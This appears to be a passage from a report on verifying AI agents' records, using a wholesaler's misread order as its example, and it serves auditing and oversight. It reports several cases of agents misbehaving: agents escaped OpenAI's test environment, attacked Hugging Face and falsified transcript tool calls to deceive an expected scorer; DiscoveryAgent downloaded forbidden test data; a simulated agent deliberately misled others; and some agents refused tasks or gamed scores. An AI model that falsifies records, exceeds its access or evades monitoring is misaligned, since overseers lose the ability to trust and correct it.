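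Editing a source can change more than the fact being tested. Wallat and colleagues recovered the original statement in only 63–70% of reruns. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, 19–24% of answers contained neither the true value nor the false one. Models can also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B disputed the altered source and gave both the false date and the date it treated as correct. Stronger models may well do this more often, and a model that detects a possible error may not behave as it did with the original source.

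Agents add another difficulty because their actions change the world. By the time someone investigates the Leeds complaint, the order has a different status, so the harness has to supply the order system's stored replies in the rerun. If the agent then requests something it didn't request before, the harness has no stored reply to give it.

The practical answer is to run both versions several times and compare the rates. Suppose the agent holds the Leeds order in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it. That difference is good evidence that the note matters. If the counts were 12 and 10 instead, the test would provide very little evidence, although a single pair of runs could easily have suggested that the note matters.

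### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the sources' influence in the model's calculations, such as the probability it gives each possible next word or its internal activity as it reads. The simplest method compares the probability of a word with and without the sources. If the model gives "2016" a high probability even without the passage, it may not have needed the passage.

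Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They scored each method by how often it would rank a claim from memory above one from the passages, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word, with and without the passages, scored about 0.79 on average. Methods that measured the effect of removing passages mostly scored around 0.6, and the support checker scored 0.51.

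Even 0.79 isn't good enough to act on. Flagging a citation as false helps only if enough of the flags are right. If *c* is the cost of missing a false citation, relative to the cost of wrongly flagging a good one, the share of correct flags has to exceed:

1 / (1 + *c*)

If missing a false citation is as harmful as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flagged citations that are false exceeds 0.5. The best share any of the six models reached was 0.45. If a miss is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.25, which some of the models exceeded.

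This comparison detects what a model knew, which may differ from what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passage for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Methods that examine the model's internal activity might do better, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them. These methods also need access to the model's weights, so they are of little use to a wholesaler that rents a model over the internet.

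### Matching the text without rerunning anything

Because reruns are expensive and methods that look inside the model need special access, some systems look for similar wording in the agent's output and its sources. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lenovo that runs beside an agent and links each sentence the agent writes to a passage in its input or to the model's own knowledge.

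For each output sentence *s*, the system searches each source for the best window, which is a continuous stretch of words. It represents every word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers, and scores each window *w*:

*score*(*w*) = *m*(*s*, *w*) × √*len*(*w*)

To calculate *m*, it finds the closest match in the window for each word of the sentence and averages the similarities. Multiplying *m* by the square root of the window's length favours longer passages. A four-word window with an average match of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while a nine-word window with an average match of 0.6 scores higher, at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

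The system then compares the meaning of the whole sentence with the best window from each source and picks the source with the highest similarity. If that source is original text, the system uses the similarity as its confidence in the link and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it linked a sentence to the user's prompt with 72% confidence and attributed the other 28% to the model.

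Choosing one window per source works better than comparing the output with every line. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the type of source: the user's prompt, a web page or the model.

| Model that wrote the answers | Best window | Line by line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.794 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.723 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.657 | 0.571 |

Line-by-line matching does badly because a web page may have thousands of sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, so some sentence on the page is likely to look similar by chance. Line-by-line matching was also much slower, taking 206 to 355 seconds compared with 12 to 15.

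The test set is small, with 71 sentences from ten Chinese question-and-answer cases. A model suggested the labels, and a person then reviewed them. The labels were made for answers from another model, Qwen3.6-35B, but the table scores new answers to the same questions, so some labels may not fit. In longer sessions assembled from the same cases, accuracy was 0.55 to 0.63. The confidence figures were also a poor guide to which type of source was right. For two of the models, they were off by about 45 percentage points on average.

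Similar wording would not establish influence even if the labels were perfect. A model may have learned a fact in training and state it in much the same words as a web page in its input. LMLineage would then assign nearly all the confidence to the page, although the page may have made no difference. If the model paraphrases a source heavily, LMLineage assigns more confidence to the model's own knowledge, although the source may have been decisive. The labels have the same limitation because they come from reading the text, not from rerunning the model without a source.

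This affects how Hou and colleagues use the links. Their system looks for documents that no output sentence has matched for two turns. When such documents take up enough of the input, it replaces each one with a summary of one or two sentences and leaves the user's instructions unchanged. In ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway through, it never replaced the wrong document, but it found the outdated one in only three. In the other seven, the system had attributed all the output to the user's question from the start, so it never recorded that the agent had used the document.

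A test with changing topics can't show what happens to a document that affects the agent's output without being mentioned in it. Suppose a file in the agent's input contains the rule "No deliveries to Leeds on Fridays", and the agent schedules Thursday deliveries without mentioning the rule. No output sentence resembles the file, so the system may treat it as unused and compact it. If the digest leaves out the rule, the agent may start scheduling deliveries to Leeds on Fridays.

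Matching can still narrow a search. If an agent has read forty documents, a reviewer can use the matches to choose a few for the slower rerun tests. The record should label each match as an inferred link and name the method that produced it, so that later readers don't mistake it for evidence of influence.

### What the agent's written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a source record of what the model wrote, but it is not an observation of how the model computed its answer. Any link stated there between a passage and the answer is therefore only a declared link, like a citation.

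*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, requires faithful reasoning to be consistent with the answer and to influence it. The benchmark tests influence by adding reasoning that argues for a different position and checking whether the model's position changes. A model that gives the same answer whatever its reasoning says would fail this test, even if it had written a flawless argument.

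There is good evidence that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, reviews several studies. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' justifications failed to mention the part of the input that had driven their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2026 that even frontier models produce justifications after the fact. Another 2026 study tracked which answer nine models were leaning towards internally at each step of their reasoning, and found that it matched the answer in the text at only 61.9% of steps. At the other 38.1% of steps, the text and the model's internal state disagreed, but this doesn't mean that 38.1% of explanations leave out the real cause of the answer.

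The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest what to test. If the model wrote that the order system had returned a payment error for Leeds, the reviewer can remove the error and rerun the step. If the agent still holds the order, the payment error was probably not needed for the decision.

Some providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Information can be lost in the summary too, and the reviewer can't compare it with the original. Suppose the model wrote, "She wants the rest held. Leeds shows a payment error, so I'll hold that too", and the summary reads, "Decided to hold the orders as the customer asked." The reviewer would look for signs that the model misread the customer's message and might never check the payment system. The record should label the text as the provider's summary and say that the original reasoning was unavailable.

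## How do people and models review an annotated record?

The reviewer who traced the Leeds complaint only had to compare one note with one short message. The wholesaler will now want to know how many other notes changed what a customer asked for. The agent may have written thousands, and nobody has time to read that many traces closely. A model can read them all, and people can check part of its work.

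The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced the same problem with its own tests. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles. The study produced 6,390 attempts, an average of ten per model on each puzzle, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

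AISI usually measured how often an agent solved the task. This pass rate counts all failures the same way, but the transcripts revealed some that had little to do with skill. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult puzzles, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that nobody could solve the task with the information provided. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

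### Reviewing a thousand notes

AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. It runs scanners, which are functions that read part of a transcript and return a result such as a label. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners that look for refusals, signs that the model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that aren't available. The method behind the tool comes from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), and it would suit the wholesaler too.

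Suppose the reviewer selects last month's 1,000 completed runs in which the agent wrote a note about a customer's message. She should also list the runs she leaves out, since the fault she is looking for may have stopped some of them before they finished.

Next she reads some of the runs herself. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing some runs at random and others deliberately, such as those that succeeded suspiciously fast, and including extra examples of rare but important cases. For the wholesaler, those would be messages that give different instructions for different orders. Reading roughly five turns on either side of an important moment can be more useful than reading whole transcripts.

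A keyword search can miss cases that this reading would catch. After agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues found low-scoring transcripts in which agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases. But models refused in many different words, so the search missed some clear refusals and couldn't show how common they were.

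The reviewer therefore writes a rubric, a set of written instructions for the model that will label the notes:

> Compare the agent's note with the customer's message. Label the note "changed" if acting on it would treat any order differently from how the customer asked. Otherwise label it "faithful". If the message is unclear, use "other" and explain why. Cite the message and the note.

The last sentence of the rubric matters most for checking. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, can enforce it. Docent calls the model that applies a rubric a judge. Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* explains that a developer can mark a text field in the judge's output as needing citations, and the judge must then cite specific parts of the transcript in that field. A citation is a short code such as T0B49, for block 49 of the first transcript, and Docent displays it as a link. For the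 Leeds run, the judge's output might be:

```json
{
  "label": "changed",
  "explanation": "The customer asks for Leeds to ship now (T0B1), but the note holds all orders (T0B4)."
}
```

The reviewer first tries the rubric on a small batch and opens the cited blocks. She may find that the judge labelled a note "changed" because the agent shortened a product name, so she adds a sentence to the rubric to exclude such cases. She should test the new version on different notes, because it will do well on the ones that prompted the correction. Transluce advises people who don't know exactly what they are looking for to start with a general rubric and refine it after the first results.

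Then she runs the judge on all 1,000 notes. Suppose it labels 60 "changed" and 940 "faithful". She opens the citations for all 60 and agrees with 45. But some of the "faithful" labels are probably wrong too, and the citations won't lead her to those, because she has no particular reason to open them. So she also reads a random 100 of the 940 and finds 2 that the judge should have labelled "changed". Her estimate of the total is:

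45 + 940 × 2/100 = 63.8, or about 64 changed notes

The judge's raw count of 60 was close only because its 15 false alarms nearly cancelled out the 19 or so cases it missed. The estimate is also rough, since two misses in a sample of 100 give a 95% confidence interval for the total of about 47 to 111. Reading more of the "faithful" notes would narrow that interval.

All of this assumes that the reviewer's readings are right. AISI recommends one human annotator for objective questions and several where people may disagree. The rubric above needs several. For example, if the customer wrote "Hold the rest until I confirm" and the agent noted "Hold the others for now", one person might call the note faithful while another objects that it leaves out the condition for release.

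### The reviewing model's labels are annotations too

A judge can misread a transcript just as the order agent misread the message. Its label, like the agent's note, therefore needs a link to the exact passage and a record of who or what produced it. Docent stores the IDs of the run and the rubric with every result, along with the rubric's version, and the rubric specifies the judge's model and prompt. After the reviewer corrects her rubric, she can tell which labels came from the old version. She should keep those labels, as with the conference auditor's judgements, because a rerun may not reproduce them.

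The record should also state what each label is based on. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool built on Scout that turns a long test run into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the source turns. A reviewer can see, for example, whether the agent changed activities around the time of a compaction, and open both places in the transcript. One of the tool's scanners labels sub-agents, to which a main agent delegates parts of a task. It bases each label on the instructions the sub-agent received, and *Transect* notes that the sub-agent may have done something else. A label such as "checked stock levels" would therefore show only that the main agent had asked for the check.

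Some model judges need instructions that limit what they claim. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that labels whether a model's written reasoning matches its final answer, and gives a confidence rating and a short justification. The scanner's prompt instructs it not to assess whether the answer is true or make claims about the model's internal processes. These limits make sense because the scanner has only the model's written output to go on.

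A model can check a judge's labels against the log to catch mistakes. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where agents gather food, exchange messages and leave written objects for others to find. An observer model, the AI Anthropologist, reads the logs afterwards and can't affect the simulation. It tags each agent's behaviour, for example as cooperation or aggression, with references to the log, a description and a confidence score. In a second pass, it compares the tags with the raw log and corrects any errors.

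One of the simulated agents left a notice saying that food was sparse in the south, after writing in its logged reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the path clear for itself. A careless tagger who read only the notice could easily take it for a helpful warning and file it under cooperation, so the second pass should go back to the log.

However, the same observer does both passes, so if it misunderstands what a tag means, it may well approve its own mistakes. *TerraLingua* acknowledges that the observer can misclassify events. Having a person or a different model check a sample would be a more independent test.

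### When a report cites summaries of summaries

Reviewers often want an explanation as well as a count. Docent includes an agent that investigates a whole collection of runs by combining database queries with a model's reading of individual transcripts, then produces a report with citations. Transluce used it to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The agent's instructions were to find the tasks where the newer model did worse, compare its failed runs with the older model's successful ones, and check whether the differences it found had affected the outcome.

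Docent keeps the steps of such an investigation in a "reading plan". Transluce describes the plan as the audit trail, which a reader can open to trace any claim in the report to the runs it is based on.

A step in the plan can cite only the items passed directly into it, not the items that earlier steps cited. Suppose the wholesaler's investigation has three steps. The first reads each trace and writes a summary with citations to the transcript. The second sorts the summaries into groups. The third reads the groups and writes, "The agent most often misreads messages that cover several orders." The third step can cite the groups for this claim, but not the customers' messages, because it never received them.

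The reviewer can still reach the messages by going back through the plan one step at a time. She needs to do this for the important claims, because a mistake in the first step carries into the report, just as the Leeds note carried into the shipping decision. If the last step also receives the original messages for a few examples in each group, it can cite them directly. This uses more input tokens, but she can reach the evidence in far fewer steps.

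### A research agent built to be audited

Transcripts are often hard to review because nobody organised them for that purpose. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a system for scientific research that organises its record as it works. A director agent tests one hypothesis at a time by sending requests to other agents, which write code, analyse data or search the web. After each request, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the draft report. It also saves successive versions of the code and data, so a reviewer can see what was on disk at any stage.

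Separate audit agents answer a scientist's questions about this record. In the read-only setting, they can search and read files and run shell commands, but they have no tools for writing or editing files or fetching web pages. An ordinary shell can also change files, so the record is protected only if the system restricts the shell. In a second setting, an audit agent can run new analyses. It can read the original record but not change it, and it works in a separate folder so that its scripts aren't confused with the ones under review.

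In one project, DiscoveryAgent was supposed to predict how mutations affect proteins without seeing the test data. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded some of that data anyway, and identified the round of research when it did so. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and resumed the project. With only the final report, they might never have noticed the problem, or might have had to discard the whole project.

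Another audit found that the agent had misinterpreted good data. The agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of one another, and it grouped genes whose names started with the same letters. It therefore treated all the genes beginning with CD as related, although the shared prefix doesn't mean that they are. The mistake compromised the conclusion of that round.

### How accurate is a reviewing model?

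To test auditors, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the final report on a project to classify stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a check that never took place. The auditor had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 in flagging false claims when it had access to DiscoveryAgent's record, and 0.268 when it did not. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that the auditor flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

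Half of the 50 claims were false, so an auditor that flagged all of them would have scored 0.667. The score of 0.268 without the record therefore suggests that the auditor flagged few claims. "Uncertain" is a sensible answer when there is no record to check a claim against. The experiment shows that an auditor needs the record to identify this kind of error, but it does not show that an auditor without the record is easily fooled.

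The way the record is organised also mattered. The same auditor model did worse on the records of two other research systems than on DiscoveryAgent's. In one, the report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 audits caught the error, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the other, all three audits missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was spread over several experiments in the record, with no links between them. The planted errors were harder in some systems than in others. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after an adjustment for this, though its developers designed both the record and the test.

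An auditor that does well in this test could still raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where far fewer than half the claims are false. Suppose it catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones, which would give the same F1 score of 0.965 in the test. Now give it 1,000 claims of which 20 are false:

| | Number of claims | Flagged by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 19 |
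| True claims | 980 | 34 |

Of the 53 flagged claims, 34 would be true, so nearly two thirds of the flags would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if each flag has a citation that a person can check quickly, but the flags would be a poor basis for correcting notes automatically.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make. Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, and an auditor may do worse when the record itself contains the mistake or when the fault is a matter of judgement. Dubois and colleagues say that models detect some signals well, such as explicit signs that an agent is gaming its score, but that results vary, particularly for subtler signs. They recommend combining model scanners with human checks.

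In another experiment, Queen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to decide whether errors people reported matched those planted in a paper. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 53 of 54 reports. This shows that the judge is stable, but it could still be consistently wrong, so the researchers also compared its answers with earlier assignments and settled two disputed reports themselves.

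### People with an audit agent

That second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed a paper from DiscoveryAgent's record with 36 errors planted in it. Queen and colleagues had already removed errors that were too obvious or nearly impossible to find in the hour each reviewer had. Four reviewers received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent.

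| Average per person | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. The difference is large, but the study is very small, and the groups differed in more than their access to the record. Queen and colleagues barred the group without the agent from using any AI tools, so some of the other group's advantage may have come simply from having a capable model to read the code. Separating the two effects would require a third group with an AI assistant but no checkpoints.

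Even with the audit agent, people found fewer than 10% of the planted errors in an hour. More than half of the problems they reported matched no planted error, although some of those may have been real faults in the paper. In one session, the agent wrongly reported an inconsistency in the statistics because it had compared two different quantities. It withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise.

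### Do people use the evidence they are given?

The people in that experiment only had to find errors. Most people who use an agent have other work to finish, and checking a source delays it. A link to the evidence might then do harm by making a claim look well supported to someone who never opens the link.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that partly supports this worry. Citations can increase people's trust in an answer, and people who read an explanation without checking the evidence for it may overestimate how well they understand the subject. In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations tended to make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

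Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested PaperTrail, a more detailed display of evidence that breaks an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Marking omissions would have helped in the Leeds case, where the agent's note gave no sign that an instruction was missing.

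Twenty-six researchers each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. In both, they asked an AI questions about research papers and then edited a text it had written. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail than after using ordinary citations, but they were about as confident in their finished texts and kept about as much of the AI's wording.

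The detailed evidence made people more cautious, but they didn't act on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues explain that editing was mentally demanding and that people used the AI's text to avoid some of the work. Participants liked the idea of seeing the claims laid out, but the extra information cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

The measure of reliance, however, shows how much people changed the AI's text, but not whether they changed the right things. It was based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the AI's text into the participant's version, adjusted for length. In a letter of 2,000 characters, correcting "all orders" to "other orders" takes five changes, or about 0.25% of the text, but that correction could be the one that gets the Leeds order shipped. Someone who checked every claim and found the text accurate would have no reason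 to change anything, so their edit distance could be zero.

Detailed evidence reduced trust in PaperTrail, and verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study, so these results don't support the simple objection that showing evidence makes people trust an AI too much. But they do give a good reason not to treat a link on the screen as a completed check. If the wholesaler's clerks approve notes by clicking a button, an "approved" label shows only that a clerk clicked it.

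The wholesaler can make checking easier by showing the customer's exact words beside the note, so that clerks don't have to open a link to find them. It can also require a second reading only for the few notes that would stop or redirect a shipment. To test whether the checks work, a manager can occasionally mix in deliberately wrong notes, without letting the agent act on them, and count how many the clerks catch.

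## How can a reviewer know the source record is complete and unaltered?

A reviewer can check an agent's notes against its sources only if the stored sources are what the agent received, and some agents have tampered with that record. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents involved had also falsified parts of their own transcripts.

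### Falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises, split over three visits, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board with about 1.2 million entries.

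At least 96 of the transcripts examined, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls, which showed a command or result that differed from the real one. The true share among the agents examined is probably higher, because the automated search missed some falsified records that the investigators knew about. The 7% figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's agents, because the company had launched tens of thousands and found most of these transcripts by searching for use of the message board.

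All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily spotted tests. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". They couldn't rule out larger or subtler falsifications, because those would be harder to detect.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating, so they wanted to give it a false history. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, but anyone who does grade agents on their transcripts should expect some agents to try the same thing.

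### A log the agent can edit is testimony

Agents also edited log files inside their own working environment. This didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. A source record has to come from something the agent can't control. A log that the agent can write to may be accurate, but it is the agent's own account and needs the same caution as the order agent's statement "Held at the customer's request, see message 1."

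Separate recording didn't prevent the falsified tool calls, though, and they appear in OpenAI's own transcripts. The recorder stored what it received, but that information was already false. The agent must therefore be unable to alter the software that runs the tools and reports their results, as well as the finished log.

For the Leeds order, the wholesaler could record the agent's instruction in three places. The agent could write it in a file, the harness could log the call as it goes out, and the order system could log the call when it arrives. The order system's log is the best evidence of the instruction, because the system acted on what it received. But the order system never receives the customer's message, so the wholesaler also needs the harness's copy of the model's input.

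Each log should go to storage where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. In the July incident, the message board was in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. Agents had gained administrator access to the Artifactory servers by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but couldn't exclude it. If another system had copied each message as it arrived, they could have checked the 20 July copy against those messages.

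### Comparing independent copies

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from outside OpenAI. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine elsewhere on the internet that the agents had used as a base. It then matched these to its own server logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July "that we were able to recover".

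That wording is more careful than the company's first account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a record of more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log". A reviewer cannot tell from the number of recovered actions how many are missing, although a large number can make a log look complete.

The agents had full control of the outside machine, so they could have altered its logs. Where those logs match Hugging Face's server logs, they are much more convincing, because an agent would have had to falsify both in the same way. This only works if the two records are independent. If the wholesaler's transcript and its dashboard both get their data from the same tool software, a false result from that software will appear in both.

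Different copies also contain different evidence. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent that was trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts with the agents' reasoning, found hundreds of agents that mostly seemed to be looking for information about the scorer. Hugging Face had good evidence of what happened on its servers, but far less evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

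A reviewer can also use a second copy to measure how much is missing from the first. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts. They randomly sampled messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found the author of only 3. OpenAI's later search found 6, and a larger sample confirmed that most of the activity was missing.

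OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the likely author of another 6. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly too strong for this sample alone, since one failure in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to nearly 100%. They estimated that the transcripts captured less of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many had gaps or ended early.

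The wholesaler could do the same with its orders. A reviewer would pick 100 changes at random from the order system and look for each one in the agent's traces. If she found only 70, she would know that the traces were badly incomplete. Her sample would leave out calls that the order system rejected, because those changed nothing. That gap could be serious, since most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack failed (Fortune, 2026). The order system should therefore log rejected calls as well.

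Accurate times make this matching much easier. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent had seen the time, such as in a website's reply. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The harness can avoid the problem by recording the time of each call and reply.

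### A hash chain with three entries

Comparing copies takes work, and sometimes there is only one copy. A hash chain lets a reviewer detect later changes to a single log. For each entry, software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to work out by hand. A toy version counts A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to 26 for Z. It adds the total for the entry's letters to three times the previous hash, then keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

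| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. READ EMAIL | 68 | 3 × 0 + 68 = 68 | 68 |
| 2. HOLD LEEDS | 84 | 3 × 68 + 84 = 288 | 88 |
| 3. SEND REPLY | 118 | 3 × 88 + 118 = 382 | 82 |

Suppose the company that supplies the agent wants to avoid blame for the Leeds complaint, and changes entry 2 to SHIP LEEDS. The letter total is now 97, so the hash should be the last two digits of 3 × 68 + 97 = 301, which is 01. The log still has 88, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the change. If the supplier replaces 88 with 01, the hash for entry 3 will be wrong. It should now be the last two digits of 3 × 1 + 118 = 121, which is 21, but the log has 82.

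The supplier can get round this by recomputing every hash from the edited entry onwards:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. READ EMAIL | 68 | 68 |
| 2. HOLD LEEDS, changed to SHIP LEEDS | 88 | 01 |
| 3. SEND REPLY | 82 | 21 |

The edited log is now perfectly consistent. A reviewer who has only this file can't tell that anything has changed.

The reviewer can detect the edit if an outside party, called a witness, saved the number of entries (3) and the latest hash (82) before the edit was made. The third hash in the edited log is 21, so this can't be the log the witness saw. She needs the count because the log keeps growing. If it has 50 entries by the time of the complaint, she has to know that 82 belongs to the third. The count also lets her detect if the supplier removes the last entry.

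The toy function has only 100 possible hashes, so the supplier could easily find different wording that produces 88. Nobody knows a practical way to find different wording that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

A witness protects only what was in the log when it last saved the numbers. If it saves them every midnight and the supplier edits that day's entries at five in the afternoon, the next hash will match the edited version. Saving the numbers every few minutes leaves less time for an undetected edit.

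### Unaltered, complete, correctly attributed and true

A log can pass the hash check and still mislead the reviewer. Being unaltered is only one of four properties she needs to check separately:

| Property | What it means for the Leeds record | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them | Check the hash chain against the witness's numbers |
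| Complete | No message, call or reply is missing | Compare the log with the mail server and the order system |
| Correctly attributed | The named customer, agent and model really sent or did what is in the entry | Check the logins and the identity the harness gave each run |
| True | If the entry has the order on hold, the order is on hold | Look at the order itself |

The falsified tool calls at OpenAI show how a record can have one of the first and last properties without the other. A transcript with a false result may be exactly as the recording mechanism stored it, and a hash chain would have preserved the false result.

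Attribution can fail even when the actions are well documented. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in some detail, but it didn't know which model was behind it or who was running that model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, after further investigation and contact with Hugging Face about exposed credentials, it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Each company had part of the evidence, and the connection became clear only after they had been in contact.

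The agents also had trouble with attribution. Anyone could post on their message board under any name, and one agent accidentally posted under another's. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. A signature shows that the key's holder wrote the message, but the only evidence of who held the key was the agent's own claim when it first published the key. For the order agent, the harness should therefore give each run an identity and attach it to every entry.

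### Hashes in place of the original words

Wang and colleagues' provenance survey found that descriptions of agent systems seldom mention protection against later alteration, but tools that provide it are now available. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained log. Anyone can check the chain without an account or the supplier's permission.

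The package normally sits inside the agent's own software, which is convenient for developers. But an agent that can interfere with that software may be able to feed the package false entries, which the chain will then protect. Halo-record can also take its data from elsewhere, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through. A gateway is a better choice for an agent that can run its own code, provided the agent can't get into the gateway.

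Halo-record stores a hash of each value in a call's arguments and a redacted summary, instead of the raw arguments, such as the text of a message or the details of an order. It removes anything that looks like a password, a key or personal data, which makes the log safer to show to a customer or an auditor.

Suppose the record keeps only a hash of a customer's message and the summary "Instruction to hold orders". The summary would fit the agent's misreading as well as what the customer wrote, and the reviewer can't tell from the hash which is right. If somebody has kept the message elsewhere, she can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same text. Otherwise, she can't recover the exact words from the hash.

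A summary could also mislead a reviewer by leaving out a single setting. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive call the agent made to the company's cloud service had the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the service simulate the action instead of carrying it out. Without that setting in the summary, a simulated deletion would look the same as a real one.

Hashing does not always keep a value secret. If a field can contain only "ship" or "hold", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the software mixes in a secret value before hashing. Pattern-based redaction can also remove an order number that resembles a card number, or miss a password in an unusual format.

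The wholesaler would do better to store the original message in a restricted archive and put its hash in the chain. Most people would see only the log, while a reviewer with permission could open the message and check it against the hash.

### Who should hold the copy?

The company that runs the agent usually holds the log, and may also be the party most harmed by its contents. If that company also runs the witness, it can rewrite the log and the witness's numbers together. Help Net Security notes that a witness the company runs itself proves the log's integrity to the company but not to its customers.

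An outside witness doesn't need to see the messages, because it stores only a count and a hash. The wholesaler's customers could even receive those two numbers by email each night. Kuan has a commercial interest in the idea because he plans to charge for a witness service, but the hash example shows that an outside party is needed.

If the company's own log disappears, an outside witness who holds only the hashes can prove that the log existed but can't restore it. A witness with a full copy could restore it, but sharing that copy exposes customers' messages to another organisation. A reasonable compromise is to keep a second full copy inside the company, under a team that neither builds nor runs the agent, and to send only the hashes outside.

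Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that their transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign that it was wrong. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each transcript to an outside party as the run ended, the reviewers could have checked this themselves. A count of all runs would also have helped them judge whether the company had left any out.

### What access do investigators need?

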